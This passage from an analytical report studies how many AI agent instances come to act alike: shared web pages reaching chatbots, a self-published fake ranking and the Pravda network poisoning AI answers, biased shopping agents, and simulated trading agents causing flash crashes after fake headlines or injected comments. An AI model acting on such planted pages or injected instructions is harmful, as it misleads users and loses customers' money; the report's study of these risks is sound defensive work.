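Assuming constant correlation is harder to defend. *A stochastic correlation extension of the Vasicek credit risk model* (2026) cites evidence that estimated correlations vary considerably between loan portfolios, and that averaging them can make large losses look much less likely than they are. Assuming a bell curve for Z is also questionable, because some inputs, such as a planted instruction on a web page, are either present or absent. The two-state burst model probably suits those better, while the threshold model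 more naturally fits prices and other inputs that vary by degree.

### What mixing model families removes

If copies of one model tend to act alike, running several models from different developers seems an obvious remedy. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, show with a simple split of the variance why this helps only partly. They start from the residual, the part of each agent's action that remains after subtracting its response to the real state of affairs. For a trading agent, the real state of affairs is the gap between a share's price and its true value. They then write

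residual = family part + common part + private part

The family part is the same for all agents of one model family and reflects how its developer built and trained it. The common part is the same for every agent that faces the same information or circumstances, whatever its family. The private part differs from agent to agent. If the three parts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance.

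Suppose the family part accounts for 30% of the variance, the common part for 20% and the private part for 50%. Two agents from one family share the family and common parts, so their correlation is 0.5. Two agents from different families share only the common part, so their correlation is 0.2. In a large population from a single family, the variance floor is 50% of one agent's variance. With two families of equal size it falls to 35%, because their separate habits partly cancel, and with five it falls to 26%. It never falls below 20%, because every family reads the same information.

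The common part can include more than text. In the simulated market that Ross and colleagues built, it arose mainly because all agents started with the same holdings and so ran out of cash or shares at about the same time.

The split probably overstates the benefit of mixing because it treats the habits of different families as independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found strongly correlated errors in models from three developers, and Ross and colleagues found that having the same developer did not significantly predict how similarly two trading models behaved. If families share most of their habits, those habits belong in the common part, which mixing does not affect.

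In another respect, the split may understate the benefit, because it assumes that every family responds equally strongly to the shared information. Jiao, Yao and Thill (2026) drop that assumption in *The Geographic Moran Effect*, which studies how places respond to a common influence. They multiply the influence by a sensitivity that varies by place and can be negative, and apply the method to county results in US presidential elections.

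The same multiplication applies to model families. If half the instances belong to a family that is unaffected by a certain text, the average sensitivity to that text is halved. Variance depends on the square of the average sensitivity, so the text's contribution to the floor falls to a quarter. Mixing families can reduce the effect of a shared text, but only if the families respond to it differently.

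### Agents that keep running

The calculations so far treat each period separately. But an agent that runs for weeks carries things over between periods, such as the shares it bought on Monday or a note it wrote to itself. Ecologists have a theory for populations with this kind of memory.

Canadian lynx numbers rise and fall in a cycle of about ten years, and the peaks come at nearly the same time across the country. In *The Statistical Analysis of the Canadian Lynx Cycle*, Moran (1953) described the catch in one region with an equation in which each year's figure depends on the two previous years and a random shock. He showed that if two regions follow the same equation, their lynx numbers have the same correlation as their shocks. Weather common to both regions could therefore synchronize populations that never meet, even if weather doesn't cause the cycle. Ecologists call this the Moran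 effect.

A version with one year of memory shows why. Let each population follow

xₜ₊₁ = a · xₜ + eₜ

where x is the population's distance from its long-run average, a is the fraction of it that carries over to the next year and e is the shock, with variance σ². Each year the variance of x becomes a² times its previous value plus σ², and it settles at σ²/(1 − a²). The covariance between two populations whose shocks have correlation ρ settles in the same way at ρσ²/(1 − a²). Dividing the second by the first leaves ρ.

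This works only if a lies between −1 and 1, so that starting differences fade. When two populations have identical weather, the difference between them after t years is aᵗ times the original difference. If a is 0.5, a thousandth of the difference is left after ten years. If a is 0.99, 90% is left, and if a is 1 the difference never shrinks. Under Moran's own equation for the lynx, differences shrink by about 12% a year and halve roughly every five years.

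Physicists express the same condition with the Lyapunov exponent λ (lambda), the rate at which a small difference grows or shrinks. According to *Effect of noise on coupled chaotic systems*, an initial difference changes roughly in proportion to exp(λt), so it dies away when λ is negative. Common noise can make λ negative. In *Synchronization of Chaotic Systems by Common Random Forcing*, systems that stayed completely out of step without noise synchronized perfectly when they received the same sequence of random numbers and the noise was strong enough. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Stable Synchronisation in Random Dynamical Systems* (2014) notes that synchrony is less remarkable if all the systems would have settled into the same stable state without noise.

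Some AI agents probably meet the condition. Agents that check a price every ten minutes, act on the latest figure and keep no notes lose their starting differences almost at once. So do agents whose software regularly deletes old text from their context. If many such agents follow the same feed, they should come to act alike even if they started with different tasks.

Other agents keep their differences. Suppose one agent rereads its notes before every decision, and they include a rule that its client must never sell at a loss. The rule affects its decisions as much in week ten as in week one, which corresponds to a = 1. A difference can also grow if an early note leads the agent to look for supporting evidence and add it to the file. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, earlier reasoning shaped a model's later answers, which suggests that stored text can have a lasting influence.

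Agents can still act together when the differences between them last. When a equals 1 and two agents receive identical shocks, they move up and down in parallel and the gap between them stays the same. A fall in price may then push both agents past the threshold for selling, or only the one that was already closer to it.

Moran's result also requires that the populations follow the same equation. If one population carries over half of its deviation each year and the other carries over nine-tenths, even identical weather produces a correlation of only about 0.69. Agents with different instructions or memory systems would presumably show a similar loss of correlation.

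In a community of several species, the correlation between separate populations depends on how the species affect one another as well as on the disturbances the populations share. *Integrating Theory and Experiment to Explain the Breakdown of Population Synchrony* (2016) reports an experiment in which researchers grew the same microbial community in pairs of isolated reactors and exposed each pair to correlated disturbances. The response may also not be proportional to the input. Moran thought that a weaker correlation in the weather might then be enough to synchronize the lynx, much as a weak regular signal can set the rhythm of some electrical oscillators.

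Moran's evidence from the lynx was modest. Winter temperatures in Edmonton and Winnipeg had a correlation of 0.68, but temperature was only loosely related to lynx numbers. He concluded that the data were consistent with his explanation but did not prove it.

Moran's reasoning applies to AI agents if their starting differences fade, which would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could give two groups of agents different notes, let both follow the same news feed for several weeks, and record how often agents in different groups make different decisions. If that rate falls toward the rate within each group, the starting differences are fading.

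## Widely read web pages: how they reach many instances and how much they count

A battery on a tariff receives the price automatically, but an AI instance has to search for a web page or open it, usually because of something in its own conversation. Even so, many different conversations lead to the same few pages, because a search uses only a small part of what makes each conversation different.

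### From a question to a few passages

Suppose three tenants ask an assistant about their deposits. One has faded curtains, another has a scratched floor, and the third has a landlord who doesn't answer emails. Each describes the flat and the dispute in several paragraphs. If the assistant decides to search, it writes a query of a few words, such as "landlord deposit deductions normal wear". It could write that query, or one very like it, for all three tenants, leaving out the details that distinguish their cases.

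The search system looks up the query in an index, a stored collection of web pages arranged for fast text search. Thousands of pages may match, so a ranking program sorts them by how well they fit the query and by signs of quality, such as links from other sites. The system then places passages from the top pages in the model's context, and the model writes an answer from those passages, the conversation and what it learned in training. Engineers call this procedure retrieval.

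The private context matters when the model writes the query and again when it writes the answer, so the tenant with the scratched floor may still get advice that the other two don't. But the index and the ranking work mainly from the query, so people with different problems can receive the same page.

Exposure is the product of several shares. Suppose 10,000 instances get questions about deposits. If 60% of them search, half of those searches return a particular guide, and the system puts a passage from it into the context in 80% of those cases, exposure is 24%, or 2,400 instances.

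Even the same question doesn't always produce the same answer. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (*Ask Again*, 2026) sent 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, each 50 times for Germany and 50 times for the United States. The questions called for lists, such as recommended products or warning signs of an illness. Two answers from one system to the same question put different items first 32% of the time.

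The researchers also scored how similar the lists were, from 0 to 1, with most weight on the top items. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question scored 0.73 on average. Pairs that also used the same search query and cited the same websites scored 0.82. The researchers could not separate the possible causes of the remaining differences, which include random sampling, sources the systems did not display and experiments by the companies.

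All the requests were anonymous single questions, so no private context could make the answers differ. Answers in real conversations on the same topic would presumably agree less. Agreement also varied widely between questions. In about a quarter of the combinations of question, system and country, the same item came first every time. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini always put the buffalo race Kambala first, while Perplexity always gave the same three other sports.

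### How concentrated the sources are

Researchers often measure concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if every website gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if a few websites get nearly all of them. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found an index of 0.68 for four AI search systems combined. Among the individual systems, ChatGPT had the highest index, 0.65, and Microsoft's Copilot had the lowest, 0.49.

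News is a clearer example. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that the 20 most-cited outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, compared with 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's. A false report in one of OpenAI's top 20 outlets could therefore reach many conversations on that system and far fewer on the others.

AI search isn't necessarily more concentrated on a few websites than traditional search. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that the AI systems it tested spread their citations slightly more evenly over websites than traditional search engines did. Users of a traditional search engine also see the same top results, but they choose which links to open and how to use them.

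Systems also differ in which sites they cite most. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that some Chinese systems disproportionately cited their parent companies' websites. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's sites, 13.7 times the share those sites received on other systems. ByteDance's Doubao showed almost as strong a bias toward ByteDance's sites. Instances on different systems may therefore read different pages even when their users ask the same thing.

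Most of these studies count websites, but a shared input is a particular text. Two answers can both cite Reddit and draw on different discussions. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) also counted pages, and found 396,188 citations to 39,043 pages on 7,234 websites over 90 days, or about ten citations per page. ChatGPT cited two pages per answer, and 64% of its citations went to brands' own websites. Gemini cited about ten pages per answer, mostly on other sites. Each page probably influences an answer more when the answer draws on two pages than when it draws on ten.

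The counts depend heavily on how researchers run the tests. *What Drives AI Citations?* found no citations in 96% of Perplexity's answers, whereas *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* found at least one in every Perplexity answer. ChatGPT averaged two pages, but *Synthetic Sources?* found an average of 14.7 sources. The tests presumably used different questions and settings, and the systems may have searched the web less often in some of them. None of these figures reliably estimates exposure in ordinary use.

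A citation also doesn't prove that a page influenced the answer, a point that *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) makes about the websites AI systems cite most often. A model may add a link to support something it would have written anyway, or read a page and not cite it. Citations are therefore imperfect evidence that a model read a page, and even weaker evidence that the page influenced its answer.

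### Agents that read on a schedule

Agents that run on a schedule can all read a page at the same moment. Many people who set up an agent to check a price list or a service's status page would probably choose a round time, such as 9:00.

Suppose 10,000 agents each read a page once a day. If the reads are spread evenly, there are about seven a minute. If every owner chooses 9 a.m., nearly all the reads happen within a minute or so, and the actions that follow are almost as close together. A random delay of up to ten minutes, like the one for British car chargers, would reduce the peak to about 1,000 reads a minute.

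Some agents also open a file of standing instructions at the start of each task. If thousands of them load the file from one address, a single edit enters each agent's context when that agent starts its next task. No search or ranking program decides which agents receive the edit, so nearly all of them do.

When a page changes, stored copies can spread the effect over time, because some agents may keep using yesterday's version while others load the new one. The citation studies tested questions put to chatbots, so they don't measure how many agents read the same page on a schedule.

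### A page with nothing to contradict it

In early 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website. He invented a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first. He recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim to people who asked about it.

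Germain wrote a second fake page about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. During the interview, the host searched for the subject, and Google's AI summary named two of the officers he had invented. But when a reporter at Business Insider published a rival hot-dog page ranking herself first, the AI system she tested still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had also repeated his ranking, even though he explained in the BBC article that the ranking was false.

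The subject made the trick easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that data on Google searches for it showed a flat line. No genuine rankings contradicted Germain's page, and a model is unlikely to have learned anything about the subject in training. Instances that found the page therefore often accepted its claims, but hardly anyone had a reason to ask about the subject before the story became news.

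The people who tested the claim also asked nearly the same question, with little else in the conversation. Their tests show that one page can determine the answer to a narrow question, but not that it would affect an instance helping someone plan a barbecue, which would probably never search for competitive eaters among journalists.

Product recommendations are easy to manipulate and reach much larger audiences. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, he says, it cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. Many people ask which accounting software to buy, and they may all get an answer based on the same advertisement.

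### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that promote the Kremlin's views. It republishes material from Russian state media and sympathetic influencers and writes nothing of its own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, report in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They also reported that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time. NewsGuard's test used 15 false stories, according to The Decoder.

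An instance can read such a claim without opening any of the network's websites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network on Wikipedia, on X and in chatbots' answers. Lawfare describes how a story repeated across many fringe sites can enter the text that AI systems summarize. Several pages may then seem to confirm one another even though they all copied the same source.

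*LLMs grooming or data voids?* found a much smaller effect. On April 22, 2025, the study tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 from Britain and Switzerland. It ran four instances of each chatbot in each country and gave every instance the same 13 prompts, all based on false claims. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported the false claim (5%) and 34 cited a Pravda website (8%).

Four of the 34 answers that cited the Pravda network used it to support the false claim. In about two-thirds of the other 30, the chatbot warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation. The rest presented it as one side of conflicting reports. If citing a page means the instance had read it, uptake was about 12%. About 17 other answers supported a false claim without relying on a Pravda link. In those cases, the chatbots may have found the claim elsewhere or made a mistake.

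The researchers attribute most of the citations to data voids, subjects with little reliable coverage. Five of the 13 prompts closely matched obscure details in Pravda articles, and these produced 20 of the 34 citations. Five prompts taken from NewsGuard's report produced the other 14. The remaining three prompts concerned well-known false claims that major news organizations had already debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them included a Pravda link.

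The gap between 33% and 5% probably has several causes. The two tests used different chatbots and mostly different prompts. The researchers also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their study was small and tested four models that are now old. It also didn't repeat the questions with web search turned off, so it doesn't show what each model would have answered without the pages.

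The audit allows a rough estimate of how closely instances of one chatbot, Gemini, agreed. Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers, and two instances differed in 17% of cases on average. Two independent instances with the same rate of support would differ in about 23% of cases, so the pairwise correlation is about 0.27. The estimate rests on only 14 supporting answers, and every instance received the same prompts. In real use, few people would ask about such obscure claims, and those who did would word their questions differently.

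The audit and the hot-dog page together suggest that a false page has the most influence when few people ask about its subject. Popular subjects usually have many better sources, which can keep the false page out of the context or contradict it there. Breaking news may be an exception, because many people ask about an event before reliable reports exist. A false page could then have both high exposure and high uptake for a few hours.

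### Position, badges and wording in online shops

Shopping agents can read the same product listing even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Each agent then chooses a product, so it is easy to see whether their choices match. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review of research on AI shopping agents, finds early signs that their purchases vary less than people's, but notes that few studies have examined what this means for total demand.

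In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested three models from 2025 in a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. An AI agent looked at the page and put one product in the cart. The researchers shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels to measure the effect of each.

All three AI models preferred the top row but favored different positions in it. The table shows the share of purchases that each AI model's favorite position would get if all eight products were identical, according to the fitted model. If position had no effect, that share would be 12.5%. The last two columns show how a label changes the share of purchases for a product that would otherwise get 10%.

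| Model | Favorite position | Its share | With "Overall Pick" label | With "Sponsored" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second | 27% | 24.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first | 37% | 19.9% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third | 20% | 42.6% | 7.9% |

Position makes agents' purchases more alike only if the agents see the products in the same order. If a shop shuffles the list for each visitor, agents' preference for the top row spreads purchases over different products. A label such as "Overall Pick" stays with its product, so it can direct agents to the same product even in a shuffled list.

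Rewording a product's description can have a similar effect. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing any features. They ran 200 trials with the old text and 200 with the new. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Three-quarters of the tests showed no statistically significant change, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini.

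The agents in these tests had almost no private context. The standard prompt said that the customer had no particular requirements and asked for something that would suit a typical person. When the researchers instead specified a budget, color or brand, the newest models almost always followed these requirements. An instruction to prioritize price also weakened the effect of the "Overall Pick" label, although position still had some effect. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

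Agents that serve customers with clear requirements should therefore agree less than those in the main experiment. A customer who wants a red phone cover for under $15 rules out most of the products on the page. But the listing may still determine which of the remaining products the agent buys.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) gave its simulated customers different requests, each for one to three dishes or services and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating. Their agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them and accepted an offer. In a test with three identical businesses, the strongest models showed almost no preference for any position in the search results. But all the models favored the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time.

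GPT-4.1 was tested in both experiments, but position had a strong effect only in Allouah's. This is probably because Allouah's agents had to buy directly from the list, while those in the simulated marketplace could contact several businesses first. In such a marketplace, the business that replies fastest could win many customers whose requests have little in common.

A model update can also change what agents buy from the same page. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row. If every agent had run on that model, their purchases would all have shifted at once.

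### Fifty buyers with different needs

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), by the same researchers who ran the experiment with shared identifiers, comes closer to the case of instances with different contexts. The study simulated 50 companies that each needed a trucking firm every day for 30 days. An AI model acted for each company and ranked its top three choices from a list.

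Each agent had its own load to ship, a record of its last five shipments and a fixed priority, such as low cost or reliability. The trucking firms' prices, ratings and capacities were the same for every agent. In the standard version, GPT-5.4 mini made the choices and each agent's list contained all 20 firms.

On the first day, 14 to 37 of the 50 agents, depending on the simulation, made the most popular firm their first choice. An even split would have given it two or three. No firm could carry more than 70 tons a day, enough for about four average loads. When the researchers gave the same set of firms to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three chose the same firm most often. In one simulation, that firm was the cheapest of the established firms with high reliability, so choosing it made sense for each company separately.

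The agents' priorities affected their choices. In one simulation, a single firm remained dominant for the whole month. In the last week, companies that cared most about reliability, capacity or experience on their route chose it first 58% to 68% of the time, while companies that cared most about cost never did. Private context therefore reduced the concentration when it gave an agent a reason to choose another firm. Load size and shipping history evidently had much less effect.

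The researchers also varied the number of firms on each agent's list, which separates how often agents saw a firm from how often they chose it when they did. With three firms drawn at random from 20, the favorite appeared on 15% of lists, and agents who saw it chose it 57% of the time. When every list included all 20 firms, agents chose it only 14% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives the favorite about 9% of all choices with short lists and 14% with full ones. Longer lists increased concentration because more agents saw the same firm, even though each agent who saw it was less likely to choose it.

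The first-day rush ended after the popular firm turned away most of the loads and raised its price, which sent many agents elsewhere. In one simulation, its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. A web page, such as a guide to tenants' deposits, has no such limit on how many readers it can serve.

Showing each firm's remaining capacity was the only change that clearly reduced concentration. By the end of the month, the three most popular firms received 29% of first choices, compared with 46% without this information. The displayed capacity fell with every booking during the day, so agents that chose later saw different figures. Splitting the companies among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lowered the share only to 41%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in five simulations. Whether the agents all saw the firms in the same order also made no clear difference.

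## False headlines and falling prices read by many trading agents

The trucking agents in the last experiment chose a firm once a day, so a popular firm had time to raise its price before they chose again. Stock traders can act on the same news within minutes, and their selling lowers a price that other traders are watching. Two hoaxes caused sell-offs of this kind long before anyone used a language model to trade.

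On August 24, 2000, Mark Jakob emailed a fake Emulex press release to his former employer, the news-release service Internet Wire. According to the release, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating Emulex, a technology company in California, the chief executive had resigned, and the company was lowering its earnings for the previous quarter. Several news organizations republished it the next day. In the following 16 minutes, according to the SEC (2001), traders exchanged 2.3 million shares and the price fell from $103.94 to $43, cutting the company's market value by $2.2 billion. The Nasdaq exchange halted trading. After the hoax was revealed, the price rebounded and closed at $105.75. Jakob had made about $241,000 and avoided $97,000 in losses.

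On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reported that the Dow Jones index fell from 14,697 to 14,554, about 1%, and quickly recovered. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly wiped $136.5 billion off the value of the companies in the S&P 500.

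It is unclear whether programs that read the news caused the fall in prices after the AP hoax, although they are often blamed for it. Some trading firms had software that scored the words in news stories as good or bad for a share. But the market analyst Eric Hunsader told Fortune (2013) that the first high-frequency trading firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, although most of their programs respond within milliseconds. He thought people had probably made the first trades and the programs had joined in as prices fell. If he is right, the tweet was the shared input for the people, and the falling price was the shared input for many of the machines.

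### The same commentary for every agent

Language models can read a news story and a price together, so a trading agent built on one may respond to both. Ross and colleagues first tested how similarly different models trade. They gave seven models 64 invented market situations, which varied in the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the opinions of analysts. Each model answered five times per situation, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then compared all 21 pairs of models on their residuals, the part of each model's trades that the gap in value did not explain.

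The more capable two models were, the more closely their residuals agreed. Capability, measured by users' votes or by a test of knowledge and reasoning, strongly predicted agreement, but a shared developer did not. The variance floor was about half of one model's variance, which implies an average correlation of nearly 0.5.

That figure probably overstates how closely single instances would agree, because averaging five answers removes much of the random variation between them. The 21 pairs also come from only seven models, so they are not independent evidence for the link with capability. The residuals still include each model's response to the price trend and the analysts' opinions, so two capable models may agree without sharing a mistake, simply because both understood the same opinion.

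Agreement among AI agents was useful in the first market Ross and colleagues simulated. The share's true value began at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to $90 after two-thirds. The AI agents saw the price, its recent history, their own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. The other traders bought and sold at random. As AI agents replaced random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value.

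In markets with only AI agents, the average gap between price and value was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders for a gap of a given size. All the agents pushed the price in the same direction at the same time, which helps a market when the information is accurate. But Ross and colleagues also report that the AI agents made the market less stable at its worst moments.

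The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's context in every round. When the comments mixed good and bad news, the AI agents still kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. In another version, all eight comments claimed that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high. The average distance between price and true value in markets with only AI agents then rose to five to seven times the average with only random traders.

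This could happen if, for example, the true value has just risen to $120 while the price is still $100. An agent that believes the false comments will put the value at $92 to $96, so it will sell a share that is $20 too cheap. With the mixed comments, every order the agents placed moved the price toward its true value, but with the false comments, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did.

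Ross and colleagues ran each version of this test only three times. The comments both made a false claim and told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so an agent could have sold because it believed the claim or because it followed the instruction. Giving some agents only the claim and others only the instruction would separate the two. Every agent also saw the comments in every round, and none had a client's instructions or a second news source that might have given it a reason to doubt them. The experiment shows what can happen in nearly the worst case, but provides little evidence of how often agents would fall for a false story in ordinary trading.

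### Three models and a fake headline

A headline that contains no instruction is a cleaner test. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) showed market situations to GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash and asked each model for one order, to buy, sell or hold. In each situation, the account held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil, either newly bought or already down 3% from the purchase price. The share price had changed by between −6% and +6% in five minutes. Half the situations included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

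Luna sold in 77% of the cases with the headline, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in all of them. Nearly every sale covered the whole position. The reaction did not depend much on the exact story or the prompt. Luna and DeepSeek also sold in most cases when the headline reported a lower profit forecast or the chief executive's resignation, and when a longer prompt included analysts' summaries and a risk manager's advice. With the longer prompt and no headline, each sold in only 4 or 5 of 27 cases.

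Wang and Saxena also replayed four real hoaxes. All three models sold everything after reading the Emulex press release with the company's name changed. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of cases after the AP tweet and after a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on these two items, usually writing that the report needed confirmation. The models differed most after a fake tweet in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly. Gemini sold in 97% of cases, DeepSeek in 25% and Luna in none.

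Luna waited for confirmation of an attack on the White House but usually sold on an unsourced report about the company whose shares it held. Gemini's response to the AP tweet depended partly on whether it recognized the 2013 hoax. When the text named Obama, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the item a hoax. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", it sold in 96%. A model that recognizes an old hoax from its training data is still unprotected against new ones.

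In these tests, the models could not search for a second report or ask the account's owner what to do. The accounts differed only in the stock, the recent price change and the loss so far. An agent that knows its customer bought the shares for a pension in 30 years might respond differently, and Wang and Saxena tested a simple version of this.

### When a few hundred agents sell

To test how such sales would affect a price, Wang and Saxena built a simulated market in one stock with a constant true value of $100. Traders who know this value buy when the price is lower and sell when it is higher. Each AI agent manages 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, because TradingAgents, a widely used open-source design, took at least that long to reach a decision. The agents decide at different moments within each 240-second period. They buy and sell with the probabilities the researchers had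 measured for the real models.

Ten minutes into the hour, each agent has a 14 in 15 chance of receiving the fake headline. Without any agents, the headline lowers the price by 0.1%. Wang and Saxena count a fall of 5% or more as a flash crash. Flash crashes occurred in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. The figures for Luna and Gemini agents were within 8 percentage points of these.

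Much of the damage comes from how fast the agents sell. Together, the 400 agents hold 120,000 shares. In a separate test without agents, a seller sold the same number over ten minutes, or 200 shares a second, and the price fell by only 2.6%. Traders who know the shares' value buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below it, so they can absorb those sales at a discount of $2.50. After the headline, the 400 agents sell about 470 shares a second, which requires a discount of nearly $6. The price fell by 9.6% in the simulation. The extra drop probably comes mostly from a rule that makes each order move the price further when the market is already volatile.

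The crash lasted only minutes, since the share's true value had not changed. But the agents had sold many of their customers' shares near the bottom. With 400 agents, customers lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings compared with doing nothing. Someone who bet on a fall and then posted the headline could have profited from these losses, much as Jakob did, without breaking into any of the agents.

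These runs used a table of measured probabilities instead of real models. As a check, Wang and Saxena let Luna decide separately for every agent during the ten minutes after the headline, given the prices that its own sales had produced. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in 5 of 5 with 400, the same as with the table.

### What differences between agents change

Wang and Saxena then made the agents or their timing less alike. The table shows the share of runs in which the headline caused a flash crash. Every row except the one with three models uses DeepSeek's behavior.

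| Change | With 200 agents | With 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Headline reaches half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Agents hold different numbers of shares | 100% | 100% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Decision cycles of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |

Whether the market crashes depends on how many agents sell at about the same time, so when the headline reaches a smaller share of agents, it takes a larger population to cause a crash. If the headline reaches half of 200 agents, about 100 sell, and the market absorbs the sales. If it reaches half of 400, about 200 sell, which is slightly more than in the standard run with 200 agents, and the market crashes.

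The closest thing in the study to private context was a sentence in the prompt that described the customer as one of five types of investor: a long-term saver, a trader who follows price trends, a value investor, a cautious retiree or a day trader. The long-term savers and value investors kept their shares after the headline, so uptake fell from 100% to 67% for DeepSeek and from 77% to 53% for Luna. With 200 DeepSeek agents, about 125 would read the headline and sell, which was too few to cause a crash in most runs. With 400 agents, about 250 would read it and sell, and the market crashed in every run.

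As with the trucking agents, private context mattered mainly when it gave an agent a reason to choose differently. Most accounts held between about 110 and 560 shares, but the agents sold all of them anyway, and the total stayed the same. Mixing the three models hardly helped either, because all three sell on this headline. A market of Luna agents did not crash after the AP tweet, so a mixture would presumably have done better there.

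Giving each agent its own decision cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds helped most. This spread the same sales over up to ten minutes, and 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs. With 600 agents, the market still crashed in 97% of runs. Part of the improvement comes from slower trading, because the average cycle in this test was 330 seconds instead of 240. Keeping the average at 240 seconds would have better isolated the effect of scattered timing.

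Agents can also spread out their sales by splitting them into parts. When each agent sold in two equal parts over one cycle, 200 agents crashed the market in 13% to 17% of runs, but they never crashed it when each sold in four. With 400 or more agents, the market crashed in every run, whether they sold in two parts or four.

The number of agents needed to cause a crash also depends on how deep the market is. The simulated stock was about as easy to move as a thinly traded one. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 is about 1% of the accounts open to AI agents that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. But all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock, read the headline and decide as one model does. Real customers own different stocks, and this difference in context is not in the simulation. It could mean that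 very few agents are exposed to news about a small company, though many more could be exposed to news about a stock that many small investors own.

### The price as a second shared input

Unlike a headline, which stays the same however many agents respond to it, a price is a shared input that changes when the agents sell. An agent that sells because the price has fallen pushes the price down further, which gives the next agent more reason to sell.

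The three models responded to prices very differently. Without a headline, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen by 6% in five minutes and the account already held its shares at a loss. Gemini often bought shares that had just fallen, but when it already had a loss, it sold in up to a third of cases.

Wang and Saxena tested this in two situations without any false news. In one, an outside trader sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which alone lowers the price by 2.6%. With 300 DeepSeek agents in the market, the fall became a flash crash in 94% of runs. Gemini agents had this effect only in larger numbers, with a flash crash in 58% of runs with 600 agents and 92% with 800. In the other situation, a much larger sale lowered the price by 9.2% on its own, about as much as the US flash crash of May 2010. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by 17.3%,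 and with 800 it fell by 23.7%. Luna agents made no difference in either situation.

Faster decisions made the damage worse. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds, the larger sale lowered the price by 35.9%, because the agents sold again before other traders had bought enough to steady the market. This resembles the cascade in Spain more than the single faults in California.

Different instructions can also make this problem worse. Luna agents with the standard prompt ignored falling prices, but those told that their customer follows price trends sold when prices fell. With the five types of investor, 400 Luna agents turned the smaller outside sale into a flash crash in every run, but they did so in no run when all had the same prompt. Mixing the three models, by contrast, reduced the price fall after the larger sale from 17.3% to 12.8%, because the Luna agents did not join the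 selling.

These results are less certain than those for the headline, which DeepSeek and Gemini sold on in every answer. Wang and Saxena had only nine answers from each model for each combination of price change, headline and position. When they repeatedly redrew those nine answers at random, 300 DeepSeek agents turned the smaller sale into a crash in anywhere from 40% to 100% of runs. For 800 Gemini agents the range was 0% to 100%, so the 92% figure is very uncertain.

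### Freezes, loss limits and stop-losses

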